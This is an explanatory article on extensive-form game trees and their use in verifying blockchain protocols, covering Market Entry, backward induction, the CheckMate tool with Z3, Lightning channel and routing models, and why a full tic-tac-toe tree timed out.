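# Why game trees grow too large to check, and how symmetry reduction, merging and pruning shrink them

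## What is an extensive-form game, and what does it mean to check one exhaustively?

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of a situation in which players move one after another. The model is a tree in which play starts at the root, each branch is a move, and each path ends at a leaf with a payoff for every player. Chess, tic-tac-toe, price wars, negotiations and the protocols strangers use to exchange cryptocurrency can all be modeled this way. Economists mostly use these trees to predict what sensible players will do. Computer scientists also use them to find flaws in protocols. They write down everything a protocol's users could do, then have a program search for a sequence of moves in which an honest user loses money or a dishonest one makes some.

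A program has checked a game exhaustively when it has accounted for every line of play that could change the answer. This is easy for small games, but trees grow exponentially with the number of moves, and even tic-tac-toe can have a tree of more than half a million nodes. Much of such a tree is repeated, and most methods for reducing the work exploit that repetition.

### A game with five nodes

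*Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its definitions with a game called Market Entry. A new company, M, decides whether to enter a market that an established company, E, has to itself. If M stays out (move n), the game ends, M gets 0 and E keeps the whole profit p. If M enters (move e), E can either ignore M (move i), in which case they split the profit, or start a price war (move pw), which costs each of them an amount a. Both a and p can be any positive amounts.

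```
M --- n ---> (0, p)
 \
  e ---> E --- i ----> (p/2, p/2)
          \
           pw ---> (-a, -a)
```

Each pair lists M's payoff first. A payoff, also called a utility, can be an expression, such as p/2 here, instead of a number. Both companies see every earlier move, so this is a game of perfect information. Games with hidden cards need a richer model.

A history is the sequence of moves from the root to a node. Market Entry has five: the empty history at the root, then (n), (e), (e, i) and (e, pw). Three of them are terminal, meaning they end at a leaf. Every node has exactly one history, so the number of nodes equals the number of histories. The part of the tree that starts at any given node is itself a game, called a subgame. The subgame after (e) has a single decision, E's choice between sharing and fighting.

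A strategy is a plan that contains one move for every node where the player could have to act, so E's strategy includes a reply to entry even if M never enters. M and E each have one such node, with two moves, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 joint strategies (one strategy for each player, taken together), and each leads to exactly one leaf. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that people don't normally use the word "strategy" this way, because a player must plan for situations that the plan itself rules out. They use this definition because other players need a belief about what would happen in those situations before they can decide what to do now. For example, M cannot choose sensibly without some view of how E would respond to entry.

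### Solving the game from the leaves up

Backward induction starts with the last decisions and works towards the root. After (e), E compares p/2 with −a and shares the market. M can therefore treat the whole subgame as a leaf worth (p/2, p/2). At the root, M compares 0 with p/2 and enters, so the solution is (e, i). In a larger tree, the same procedure settles all the nodes one move from the end, then those two moves from the end, and so on. It visits every node exactly once, after all the nodes below it.

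The order of moves matters in this argument. Suppose M plans to stay out and E plans to fight if M enters. M can't gain by changing its plan alone, because entering would start a price war. Neither can E, because its plan doesn't affect its payoff while M stays out. The pair of plans is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But E's threat is empty, because once M has entered, E does better by sharing. Osborne and Rubinstein rule out such cases with a stricter notion, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by deviating in any subgame, including subgames that play never reaches.

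Backward induction may not give a single answer when payoffs tie. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, changes one payoff in a similar entry game so that the established firm does equally well by fighting and by giving way. Backward induction then doesn't determine what the firm would do, so it also leaves open whether the newcomer should enter.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a program needs only one number per node. In tic-tac-toe, for example, X's score is 1, 0 or −1, and O's is the same number with the sign flipped. If two moves tie for one player, they also tie for the other, so it doesn't matter which one the program picks. Market Entry is general-sum, since a price war hurts both companies, so a program has to store a payoff for each player at every node. One payoff per player is not always enough. In Osborne and Rubinstein's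 ultimatum game, player 1 proposes how to divide two indivisible units, and player 2 accepts or rejects. If player 2 rejects, both get nothing. If player 1 asks for both units, player 2 gets 0 either way, while player 1 gets 2 or 0. The game has two subgame perfect equilibria. In one, player 2 would accept that proposal, and player 1 takes both units. In the other, player 2 would reject it, and they split the units evenly. To find both equilibria, a program has to pass a set of payoff pairs up the tree, in this case (2, 0) and (0, 0) from the proposal that gives player 1 both units, as Bocevska and colleagues do.

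### What a verifier is asked

An economist solves Market Entry to predict what will happen. A verifier (a program that proves or refutes properties of a model) instead checks a line of play chosen in advance. The designers of a protocol specify the line of play they intend, called the honest history, and the verifier determines whether the players' incentives support it.

Rain (2025), in *Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols*, explains why checking a game exhaustively is useful for blockchains. The protocols rely on rewards and punishments to keep users in line, and the community holds that "code is law", so whoever finds a profitable loophole keeps the money. Honest users should therefore not lose, whatever the others do, and dishonest users should not profit. Three properties make these requirements precise. Each requires that some joint strategy σ produces the honest history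 and withstands every deviation of a certain kind. Here, the honest history is staying out, (n).

**Weak immunity** covers the honest user's losses. It holds if, for every player j and every joint strategy τ,

u_j(σ_j, τ_others) ≥ 0,

where u_j is j's utility when j sticks to σ and everybody else plays τ. Let σ be "M stays out, E would share". M gets 0 whatever E has in mind. E gets p if M stays out and p/2 if M enters after all. Nobody who follows the plan can end up below zero, so (n) has weak immunity. (Weaker immunity, a relaxed version, ignores infinitesimal losses such as the nuisance of waiting.)

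**Collusion resilience** is about profit from cheating. For every group S that does not include all the players, and every τ,

sum of u_j(honest history) over S ≥ sum of u_j(τ_S, σ_others) over S.

With two players, the only groups to consider are M alone and E alone. Let σ be "M stays out, E would fight". If M deviates and enters, it gets −a, which is worse than 0. If E deviates, nothing changes because M still stays out. So (n) is collusion resilient.

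A check that considers only lone deviators could miss an attack that takes two players to carry out, such as the wormhole attack on Bitcoin's Lightning Network. *CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) models a payment that travels through three intermediaries, each of whom should earn a fee f. The outer two can pass a secret between themselves and bypass the one in the middle. Together they then collect 3f, less a tiny cost for the delay, instead of the 2f they would earn from honest play.

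**Practicality** holds if σ is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that in every subgame, each player does at least as well by following σ as by switching to any other strategy while the others keep following σ. In Market Entry, backward induction showed that E would share if M entered. M should therefore enter, so no subgame perfect equilibrium ends in (n), and staying out is not practical.

The other two leaves can serve as honest histories too:

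| Honest history | Weak immunity | Collusion resilience | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (n) | yes | yes | no |
| (e, i) | no | yes | yes |
| (e, pw) | no | no | no |

Entering and sharing lacks weak immunity because E could still harm M by starting a war after M enters in good faith. Bocevska and colleagues call a game secure only if its honest history has all three properties, so Market Entry is not secure, whichever of its three possible outcomes is chosen as the honest history.

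The two "yes" entries in the top row rest on different strategies. Weak immunity needs E to share after an entry, because fighting can push E's own payoff below zero. Collusion resilience needs E to fight, because M profits from breaking the agreement if E would share. The definitions allow the strategies to differ, on the reasoning that players can choose their defence according to the attack they face. A history with both properties therefore offers less than one might think, since E cannot both avoid a loss and deny M a gain after the same entry.

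The form of the question also explains why checking takes so much work. The verifier can confirm a property by finding one strategy that survives all deviations, but to refute it, the verifier must show that every strategy producing the honest history fails against at least one deviation. For (n), there are only two candidate strategies, which a person can test on paper.

### Why letters need a solver

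If the payoffs in Market Entry were 0, 10, 5 and −3, a program could compare them directly. When the payoffs are letters, a comparison such as p/2 ≥ 0 is a claim about infinitely many games at once. Brugger and colleagues want this generality because a protocol should be safe for every possible account balance, not only the ones someone has tested.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver handles such claims. It takes a logical formula with arithmetic in it and decides whether any values of the variables make the formula true. To prove that something always holds, the verifier has the solver search for a counterexample. For the claim that E does not lose money at the leaf (n), the solver looks for values with a > 0, p > 0 and p < 0. There are none, so the claim is proved. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) describes CheckMate, a checking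 tool that uses the solver Z3 and reports yes or no for each honest history and each property.

Sometimes the assumptions do not settle a comparison. In Market Entry they do, because a > 0 and p > 0 imply −a < 0 < p/2 < p. Bocevska and colleagues also try the game with no assumption about a. Whether M would gain by entering and being fought then depends on the sign of a, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. If a is zero or positive, (n) is still collusion resilient. If a is negative, M profits even from the "war", so both of E's replies leave M better off than staying out, and the property fails. The property has to hold in every case, so the answer is no. One unsettled comparison can therefore make a verifier go through the same tree twice.

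### Histories, positions and strategies

People describe the size of a game by counting three different things, and the numbers can be very far apart.

Histories are the nodes of the tree. The number of histories is the total number of moves available across all decision nodes, plus one for the root. Market Entry has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 histories.

A position is whatever matters for the rest of play, such as the board and whose turn it is. In tic-tac-toe, X can take the top-left corner, O the centre and X the bottom-right corner, or X can take the same two corners in the opposite order. These two histories end at different nodes but reach the same position. In Market Entry, no two histories reach the same position. Deciding what belongs in a position takes some care. Bocevska and colleagues give the example of a bank that adds up a customer's two accounts while a transfer between them is under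 way. Reading the current account and then debiting it leaves the same balances as debiting it and then reading it, but the bank notes down a different figure, which can make the total it reports wrong. The two orders therefore lead to different positions.

The number of joint strategies is the product of the numbers of moves at all the decision nodes, while the number of histories grows with their sum, so a game with trillions of joint strategies may still have a small tree. Brugger and colleagues have a small model of two parties closing a payment channel, with three decision nodes that offer 3, 2 and 2 moves. It has 8 histories and 12 joint strategies. Their full model of the same procedure has about 16 trillion joint strategies, but its tree has 221 nodes by Bocevska and colleagues' count. A program that tested a million joint strategies a second would need about half a year to check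 them all. If the payoffs were numbers, backward induction would solve the same game by visiting each of the 221 nodes once.

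## How fast does a game tree grow with more moves and more players?

If the player to move always has b choices and the game lasts d turns, the tree has b^d leaves and (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) nodes in total. With two moves per turn, ten turns give 1,024 leaves, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion.

Adding turns usually enlarges a game tree more than adding moves per turn. Ten turns with three moves each give 59,049 leaves. A fourth move at every turn raises that to 1,048,576, about 18 times as many. Keeping three moves but doubling the number of turns raises it to about 3.5 billion. Most nodes in such trees are leaves, about two thirds of them when each turn has three moves.

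*Game Modeling of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) includes a small game that fits the law exactly. Two couples choose how to spend an evening, and each of the four people picks either the activity they like or the one their partner likes. The tree has 2^4 = 16 leaves and 31 nodes in total.

In most games, the number of available moves changes during play. The same paper describes an auction in which a seller either keeps an item or sets a starting price below, at or above its worth. If the seller sets a price, three bidders take one turn each. If every bidder could always pass or make a low, fair or high bid, the tree would have 257 nodes. It has 81 because each bid must beat the previous price, and fewer kinds of bid can do so once the price is high.

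### Tic-tac-toe, move by move

In tic-tac-toe the number of moves falls by one each turn, as the squares fill up. If players always filled the board, there would be 9 × 8 × 7 × ... × 1 = 9! = 362,880 lines of play. But a game stops when someone gets three in a row, which X can first do on the fifth move. Feronato (2010), a programmer, had a computer play out every possible game and count the boards and wins after each move:

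| Moves played | Nodes | Won games | Games still going | Moves available in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 72 | 0 | 72 | 7 |
| 3 | 504 | 0 | 504 | 6 |
| 4 | 3,024 | 0 | 3,024 | 5 |
| 5 | 15,120 | 1,440 | 13,680 | 4 |
| 6 | 54,720 | 5,328 | 49,392 | 3 |
| 7 | 148,176 | 47,952 | 100,224 | 2 |
| 8 | 200,448 | 72,576 | 127,872 | 1 |
| 9 | 127,872 | 81,792 | 0 | 0 |

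Multiplying the last two numbers in a row gives the number of nodes in the next row. The nodes add up to 549,946, including the empty board. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) reports the same total from a program that walks the whole tree. Of these nodes, 255,168 are finished games. X wins 131,184 of them, O wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws.

The first two win counts can be checked by hand. For X to win on move five, X's three marks must fill one of the 8 lines, in any of 6 orders, while O's two marks go on two of the other six squares, in 6 × 5 = 30 ways. That gives 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440. For O to win on move six, the same calculation gives 8 × 6 × (6 × 5 × 4) = 5,760, but in 432 of those sequences X has already won on move five, which leaves 5,328.

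Without the rule that a win ends the game, the tree would have 986,410 nodes, so the rule removes 436,464 of them, or 44%. An early win removes more nodes than a late one. Each win on move five cuts off 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 later nodes, while a win on move eight cuts off one. Wins on move seven remove the most in total, 191,808 nodes, because they are common and each cuts off four.

The result is close to 4^9 = 262,144, the value the simple law gives for b = 4 and d = 9. The number of available moves falls from nine on the first turn to one on the last, but the game has about as many finished games as one that offers four moves on each of nine turns.

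### Strategies grow much faster than nodes

For the full tic-tac-toe tree, multiplying the numbers of moves at all the decision nodes gives the number of joint strategies:

9 × 8^9 × 7^72 × 6^504 × 5^3,024 × 4^13,680 × 3^49,392 × 2^100,224,

which is about 10^64,548. Printed in full, the number would take up about twenty pages. No method can go through the strategies one by one, however fast the computer. There would also be little point, because all of them lead to the same 255,168 finished games.

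Adding a turn increases the number of strategies far more than the number of nodes. With two moves per turn, a three-turn game has 15 nodes and 2^7 = 128 joint strategies. A fourth turn roughly doubles the nodes, to 31, but raises the joint strategies to 2^15 = 32,768, which is twice the square of 128, because the new tree has two copies of the old one under a new root, and any strategy for one copy can be combined with any strategy for the other.

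A verifier can reason about strategies without listing them. Brugger and colleagues give their solver one yes-or-no variable for each move at each decision node and require exactly one "yes" per node. The tic-tac-toe tree then needs 549,945 variables, one per branch. Finding a good assignment may still take a long search, but the problem is no larger than the tree.

### Two people closing a payment channel

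Bitcoin's Lightning Network lets two people pay each other without recording every payment on the blockchain. They deposit money in a shared account, called a channel, and agree privately on a new split of it each time one pays the other. The blockchain only needs to record the channel's opening and closing.

Someone can cheat at closing by publishing an old split that gave them more. To deter this, the protocol makes whoever closes alone wait for their money. During the wait, the other person can prove that the split is out of date and take the whole deposit.

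Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols*, modeled the closing as a game with two players, A and B, and ten kinds of move. A player can:

- close alone, with either the latest split or an old one
- propose closing together, with either a fair split or an unfair one
- sign the other's proposal
- prove that the other has cheated
- propose a new payment, in either direction, before closing
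- agree to such a payment
- do nothing

Different amounts of money don't add branches to the tree. A can cheat by any amount up to B's whole balance, but the model has a single move for this, with a variable for the amount.

Brugger and colleagues drew the 221-node tree by hand. Their figure of 16 trillion joint strategies for it is probably far too low. The number of joint strategies is the product of the number of branches at each decision node. The tree has 220 branches, and no decision node can have more than ten, because there are only ten kinds of move. If every decision node has at least two, the product is smallest when 22 nodes have ten branches each. That gives 10^22 joint strategies, over 600 million times the published figure.

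When Rain and colleagues generated the closing game with a program in 2025, they got 2,131 nodes, nearly ten times as many as in the hand-drawn tree, for the same two players and the same protocol. The hand-drawn tree had left out some sequences of moves. For instance, if A proposes closing together, B can reply with its own proposal, since either player may try to close at any time. CheckMate gave the same verdicts for both models, so the missing branches didn't hide an attack in this case, but nobody could have known that without adding them.

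### What another player adds

Adding a player usually adds turns. If each of n players takes k turns with b options per turn, the tree has b^(kn) leaves, so it grows exponentially with the number of players too. With two turns each and two options per turn, the tree has 16 leaves for two players, 64 for three and 256 for four.

More players can also form more coalitions. Collusion resilience has to hold against every group that contains at least one player but not all of them, and n players have 2^n − 2 such groups. That is 2 for two players, 6 for three, 14 for four, 30 for five and 1,022 for ten. Brugger and colleagues' formula contains one comparison for every group at every leaf. The other properties don't need a comparison for every group. Weak immunity needs one comparison per player at each leaf, and practicality only concerns the player whose turn it is.

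Bocevska and colleagues leave out the group of all players because no player is harmed if everyone colludes. They add that such a group could still harm the system, for example by creating coins out of nothing, and that their check would not catch this.

Finally, players who act independently can act in many different orders. In Bocevska and colleagues' bank example, a credit check adds up the accounts while a transfer moves money between them. Each procedure has two steps in a fixed order, so the two can be interleaved in 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 ways, two of which make the bank report a wrong total. Three such procedures would have 90 possible orders, and four would have 2,520.

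An extensive-form game has one player to move at each node, so a modeler must either include all these orders as branches, which makes the tree much larger, or fix who goes first. Fixing the order keeps the tree small but can hide the problem. If the credit check always finishes before the transfer starts in the model, checking the tree would find nothing wrong with the bank.

### A payment passed along a chain

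Lightning users can also pay people with whom they don't share a channel, by sending the money through others. Suppose A wants to pay an amount m to B through an intermediary I, who charges a fee f. The protocol takes five moves:

1. B makes up a secret and sends A its hash, a fingerprint that lets anyone recognise the secret but not work it out.
2. A locks m + f in the channel with I, who can collect it only by presenting the secret before a deadline.
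3. I locks m in the channel with B on the same condition, with an earlier deadline.
4. B collects m, which reveals the secret to I.
5. I uses the secret to collect m + f from A, and so keeps f.

Each extra intermediary adds one lock and one unlock, so a chain of four people takes seven moves and a chain of five takes nine.

The number of honest moves explains little of the tree's size. Brugger and colleagues' simplified version has five players and nine honest moves but only 17 nodes. In it, players can depart from the plan only by refusing to unlock or by having the last intermediary pass the secret to the first. The full model that Rain and colleagues generated in 2025 has 21,688 nodes with three players and 144,342,306 with four, about 6,655 times as many. The same 487 lines of code produce both the three-player and four-player trees.

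If the fourth player only added two turns to each line of play, each of those turns would need about 82 options to account for the increase. So the number of options at other turns, or the number of turns in dishonest lines, must also grow. The paper describes several modeling choices that have this effect.

One way to add moves to a game tree is to include every combination of things that could go wrong. Someone locking money might use the wrong amount, the wrong hash, both or neither, which gives four versions of the same step. A letter can stand for the wrong amount, as in the closing game, but locking a wrong amount still has to be a separate move from locking the right one.

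The rule that a player can always do nothing also makes the tree grow. Blockchain users are often strangers behind pseudonyms, and any of them might stop responding at any time. Every decision node therefore has at least two branches. Doing nothing doesn't necessarily end the game. A player who declines to collect the money may still have to decide separately whether to share the secret, and can decline that too.

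Sharing the secret makes the wormhole attack possible. In the model, a player who knows the secret can share it with any set of players who don't. If k players don't know it, there are 2^k possible sets, including the empty set, which means telling nobody. In a chain of five players, only B knows the secret at first, so B has 2^4 = 16 sets to choose from. Each player added to the chain doubles that number, and the players who learn the secret might then get to choose whom to tell.

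Each player may share the secret only once, with a set of people at the same time, which reduces the number of choices. If B could tell people one after another and stop at any point, there would be 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65 ways to share it instead of 16, even if nobody else acted in between. Rain and colleagues argue that little is lost by this restriction, since an honest player has no reason to share the secret. They still allow sharing because it lets the other players repair an attack by telling the intermediary who was cut out.

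The model also fixes the order of moves, although in reality several people could share the secret at the same moment. Players who know the secret and still have money to collect go first, starting with the earliest deadline. Players who can still share the secret go next, also by deadline. When nobody is left to act, all remaining locks expire. The 144 million nodes therefore don't include other orderings, and a model that allowed them would be larger.

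A fifth player would probably make the whole game too large to check. Even if the tree grew by the same factor again, it would have about 960 billion nodes, and the factor should rise because the number of possible sets of people to tell doubles with each added player. For five players, Rain and colleagues list only the 18,707-node unlocking phase, which starts after everyone has locked their money correctly.

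The number of players alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of a game:

| Game | Players | Coalitions to check | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two couples | 4 | 14 | 31 |
| Auction | 4 | 14 | 81 |
| Closing a channel, drawn by hand | 2 | 2 | 221 |
| Closing a channel, generated | 2 | 2 | 2,131 |
| Routing, unlocking phase only | 5 | 30 | 18,707 |
| Routing | 3 | 6 | 21,688 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | 2 | 549,946 |
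| fAsset | 6 | 62 | 1,805,409 |
| Routing | 4 | 14 | 144,342,306 |

The fAsset game models a protocol for issuing tokens that stand in for Bitcoin and other currencies. It has six players, but its tree is about 80 times smaller than the four-player routing game's. Its modelers did not have to consider every set of people with whom someone might share a secret.

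## Why did a full tic-tac-toe tree time out?

When Rain and colleagues gave the same tree to CheckMate, it had not finished after an hour on a 12-core machine with 128 GB of memory. The tree has only half a million nodes, and backward induction would visit each of them just once.

CheckMate translates the whole game into one logical formula and passes it to the solver Z3, instead of using backward induction. A game with tens of thousands of nodes can take only seconds this way. Tic-tac-toe took so long mainly because of the practicality property.

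### Turning a game into a formula

Brugger and colleagues start from the variables described earlier, one for each move, with exactly one "yes" at each decision node. The formula also requires that the chosen moves produce the honest history and that the property hold for every allowed value of the payoffs. For Market Entry, with staying out as the honest history, weak immunity becomes:

```
(n ∨ e) ∧ ¬(n ∧ e) ∧ (i ∨ pw) ∧ ¬(i ∧ pw)         one move per node
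∧ n                                               honest history
∧ ∀a, p. (a > 0 ∧ p > 0) → (
      (n → 0 ≥ 0) ∧ (e → p/2 ≥ 0) ∧ (e → -a ≥ 0)      M never loses
    ∧ (p ≥ 0) ∧ (i → p/2 ≥ 0) ∧ (pw → -a ≥ 0) )       E never loses
```

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", an arrow means "if ... then", and ∀ means "for all values of". The last two lines contain one condition for each player at each leaf. The player's own moves on the way to that leaf are to the left of the arrow, because weak immunity only covers players who stick to their strategy. E makes no move on the way to (n), so p ≥ 0 must hold unconditionally.

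Z3 can satisfy the formula by making n and i true. Then e and pw are false, and a condition with a false left side holds automatically. This is the strategy found by hand earlier.

For collusion resilience, the left side of each condition contains the moves of the players outside the deviating group, and the right side compares the group's payoff with its honest one. If M deviates alone, the conditions include i → 0 ≥ p/2 and pw → 0 ≥ −a. The first condition fails if E shares (i), so the solver must choose the price war (pw) for E.

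Practicality compares leaves with each other. For each pair of leaves in each subgame, the formula contains a condition on the player who moves first in that subgame. If the strategy leads to one leaf, and would lead to the other after a different first move, the player must not prefer the other leaf. In Market Entry, these are the conditions that matter for (n):

```
i → p/2 ≥ -a          E does not prefer fighting to sharing
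pw → -a ≥ p/2         E does not prefer sharing to fighting
n ∧ i → 0 ≥ p/2       M does not prefer entering, if E would share
n ∧ pw → 0 ≥ -a       M does not prefer entering, if E would fight
```

If pw is true, the second condition is false for positive a and p, so the solver must choose i. The honest history makes n true, so the third condition now requires 0 ≥ p/2, which is false. No assignment works, so staying out is not practical.

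### When no single strategy fits all payoffs

In Market Entry, the assumptions determine the order of the payoffs. Brugger and colleagues give an example where they don't. Player A can quit, which gives both players a, or let B choose between two leaves that are worth b and −b to B. In the honest history, A quits. If A deviates, B can always avoid a loss by choosing the first leaf when b is positive and the second when b is negative. But the formula requires one strategy that works for every b. No such strategy exists, so the formula has no solution even though the game has weak immunity.

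For such a failure, Z3 can return an unsat core, a set of conditions that is enough to make the formula unsatisfiable. CheckMate uses the core to look for a comparison that the assumptions don't settle, here b ≥ 0, and then solves the formula once for each case. Either case may need further splitting, and CheckMate answers no if there is nothing left to split on.

Each case split requires solving another version of the whole formula, so the solving time adds up. Brugger and colleagues' 2023 prototype needed 149 solver calls and 1,222 seconds for the three-player routing game, on an Apple M1 Pro with 32 GB of memory. For the hand-drawn closing game, it needed five or six calls and about 17 seconds for each honest history.

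Tic-tac-toe did not have this problem. When Bocevska and colleagues reran the 2024 version in 2025, it made one solver call for each property it managed to check.

### The running times in 2024

Rain and colleagues replaced the prototype, which was in Python, with about 2,800 lines of C++, and also improved the case splitting. They then ran both versions on 15 games, checking all four properties (weaker immunity is the fourth) for every honest history. Eight of the games have 31 nodes or fewer, and the new version needed at most 0.07 seconds for each. These are the other seven:

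| Game | Nodes | Players | Honest histories | 2024 version (s) | 2023 prototype (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 52 | 4 | 40 | 1.07 | 27.08 |
| Auction | 92 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.72 |
| Closing, drawn by hand | 221 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 | 9.60 |
| Routing | 21,688 | 3 | 1 | 6.83 | 242.54 |
| Routing, unlocking phase | 36,113 | 5 | 1 | 10.85 | 478.58 |
| Tic-tac-toe, smaller tree | 58,748 | 2 | 1 | 107.84 | 254.87 |
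| Tic-tac-toe, full tree | 549,946 | 2 | 1 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

The auction and the unlocking phase are different models from the ones with 81 and 18,707 nodes that the same group generated in 2025.

In *Scaling Game-Theoretic Security Reasoning* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, CheckMate also failed to finish the full tree within a five-hour limit on the same machine. That version did not include the smaller tree.

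The two routing games took about 0.3 milliseconds per node, while the smaller tic-tac-toe tree took about 1.8. Even at 1.8 milliseconds per node, the full tree would have taken only about 17 minutes, so the time per node must have risen further as the tree grew.

### How the smaller tree came about

Rain and colleagues write that they deliberately made the full tree larger than necessary to show the tool's limits, and that most of its branches could be removed using symmetry. They describe the smaller tree as pruned and game-theoretically equivalent to the full one, but don't explain how they built it. Rain repeats the description in the thesis chapter on the tool, also without explaining how the tree was built.

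The data published by Bocevska and colleagues include the honest history for both trees, and each is a draw in which X starts in the centre. O replies in the top right corner in the full tree and in the top left corner in the smaller tree, and every later move in the smaller tree is the mirror image of the one in the full tree. This suggests that the smaller tree keeps only one of the corner replies.

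A square has eight symmetries, counting the one that leaves it unchanged, so treating two games as the same when one is a rotation or reflection of the other can divide the number of nodes by at most eight. That would leave at least 68,744 nodes. The smaller tree has 58,748, so its builders must have removed more than those duplicates. They may have treated two moves as equivalent whenever the resulting boards were rotations or reflections of each other, even if the earlier moves didn't match.

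### Practicality took the time

The 2024 running times combine all the properties, so they don't reveal which one caused the timeout. Bocevska and colleagues timed each property separately, with a limit of eight hours. These are their times for the 2024 version, in seconds:

| Property | Routing, 21,688 nodes | Unlocking phase, 36,113 nodes | Smaller tic-tac-toe tree | Full tic-tac-toe tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
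| Weak immunity | 1.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 255.4 |
| Weaker immunity | 1.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 255.6 |
| Collusion resilience | 1.9 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 286.6 |
| Practicality | 34.7 | 4.4 | 227.8 | over 28,800 |

For the full tree, checking the first three properties took a little over 13 minutes in total, but the practicality check had not finished after eight hours. For the smaller tree, checking practicality took 92% of the total time.

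The times in this table can't be compared directly with those from 2024 because the machines were different. Rain and colleagues used a 4.7 GHz processor, while Bocevska and colleagues used two 2.5 GHz server processors with 1 TB of memory. The smaller tic-tac-toe tree took 2.3 times as long on the servers, and the unlocking phase took 2.2 times as long. The three-player routing game took 5.7 times as long, which clock speed alone can't explain. But checking the first three properties would have fitted easily within the one-hour limit on either machine, so practicality must have caused the timeout in 2024 as well.

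Weak immunity and collusion resilience took almost the same time to check in tic-tac-toe because they impose the same conditions on the game. In a zero-sum game whose honest history is a draw, ensuring that X can't profit from deviating is the same as ensuring that O doesn't lose.

### Why practicality is harder

For the full tree, weak immunity needs 510,336 conditions, two for each of its 255,168 finished games. Most of these hold automatically once the solver has chosen a strategy for each player. If X's strategy starts in the centre, for example, every condition on X in a game that starts elsewhere has a false left side. With X's strategy fixed, O can steer play to at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 different finished games, and with O's strategy fixed, X can steer play to at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 945. So at most 1,329 of the 510,336 conditions still depend on the payoffs, although the solver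 can't identify them in advance.

The strategy has to be optimal in every subgame, including those that begin with a blunder. The tree has 294,778 decision nodes. Only one square is free at 127,872 of them, which leaves 166,906 where the solver has to justify a choice.

The number of conditions is also much larger on paper. The subgame at the root contains all 255,168 finished games, which form about 65 billion ordered pairs. CheckMate can't be writing a condition for each pair. If finished games make up the same share of the smaller tree as of the full one, the smaller tree has about 27,000 of them and over 700 million pairs at the root. The Python prototype could hardly have written that many conditions in the 255 seconds it took. The program presumably groups leaves with equal payoffs, and tic-tac-toe has only three kinds of payoff.

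Grouping shortens the formula but doesn't necessarily make it easy to solve. Backward induction stores a result for each node, but Brugger and colleagues' formula doesn't, because its variables stand only for moves. To show that a position is a draw, the solver has to reason about combinations of later moves that lead to a draw, and it may have to repeat this for each position higher in the tree. This would explain why checking practicality is so slow in tic-tac-toe, where many combinations of moves lead to the same result, but neither team tested the explanation.

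### Node count, the single formula and repeated branches

The number of nodes alone is a poor explanation for the timeout. The 2024 version visits every node twice to check weak immunity, once for each player, and only once to check practicality. Practicality still took 36 times as long as weak immunity on the smaller tic-tac-toe tree, so the time can't have gone into visiting nodes. The unlocking phase has about 60% as many nodes as that tree, but its practicality check took 4.4 seconds instead of 228. Bocevska and colleagues' version of the tool, which checks subgames one at a time, visits all 549,946 nodes of the full tree and settles practicality in 37 seconds on the same machine.

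The evidence that the single formula caused the timeout is stronger. Moving from Python to C++ made CheckMate 36 times as fast on the three-player routing game and 44 times as fast on the unlocking phase, but only 2.4 times as fast on the smaller tic-tac-toe tree. Both versions use Z3, so most of the tic-tac-toe time probably goes into solving the formula, which rewriting the surrounding program does not speed up.

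The time needed to solve the formula also rises faster than the formula's size. The full tree has 9.4 times as many nodes as the smaller one, but weak immunity took 40 times as long, collusion resilience 39 times and practicality at least 126 times. The time for practicality grew faster than the square of the number of nodes, which would have meant an 88-fold rise, to about five and a half hours. This compares only two trees, though, and they differ in shape as well as size.

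It is harder to tell how much the quantifier (the "for all values" part) contributes. Weak immunity has the same quantifier and finished in about four minutes, so at least some quantified formulas of this size can be solved. Bocevska and colleagues removed the quantifier and the single large formula at the same time, so their speed-up can't show how much each mattered.

Repeated branches made the check much slower. The smaller tree is equivalent to the full one, so the other 491,198 nodes do not affect the answer. But the formula has separate variables for each copy of a branch and does not encode that they are copies. Removing the copies cut the time to check practicality from more than eight hours to under four minutes. Repetition alone does not cause a timeout, however, because the subgame-by-subgame version finishes on the full tree with all its copies.

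Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case, but real protocols also contain repetition. *Extending Game-Theoretic Security of Blockchain Protocols with Compositional Reasoning and Conditional Actions* (Bocevska, 2025) points out that the model of closing a Lightning channel contains eight subtrees with identical structure, and that CheckMate analysed such subtrees again each time they occurred.

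## How much of a tree is the same position reached by another route?

Almost all of the tic-tac-toe tree repeats positions reached by other routes. Its 549,946 nodes contain only 5,478 different boards, so the average board appears at about 100 nodes. Lomont counted the different boards with a program that walked the tree and kept a list of the boards it had already seen. The count treats a board and its mirror image as different, so it leaves out any savings from symmetry.

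The repetition builds up as the game goes on:

| Moves played | Nodes | Different boards | Nodes per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 72 | 72 | 1 |
| 3 | 504 | 252 | 2 |
| 4 | 3,024 | 756 | 4 |
| 5 | 15,120 | 1,260 | 12 |
| 6 | 54,720 | 1,520 | 36 |
| 7 | 148,176 | 1,140 | 130 |
| 8 | 200,448 | 390 | 514 |
| 9 | 127,872 | 78 | 1,639 |

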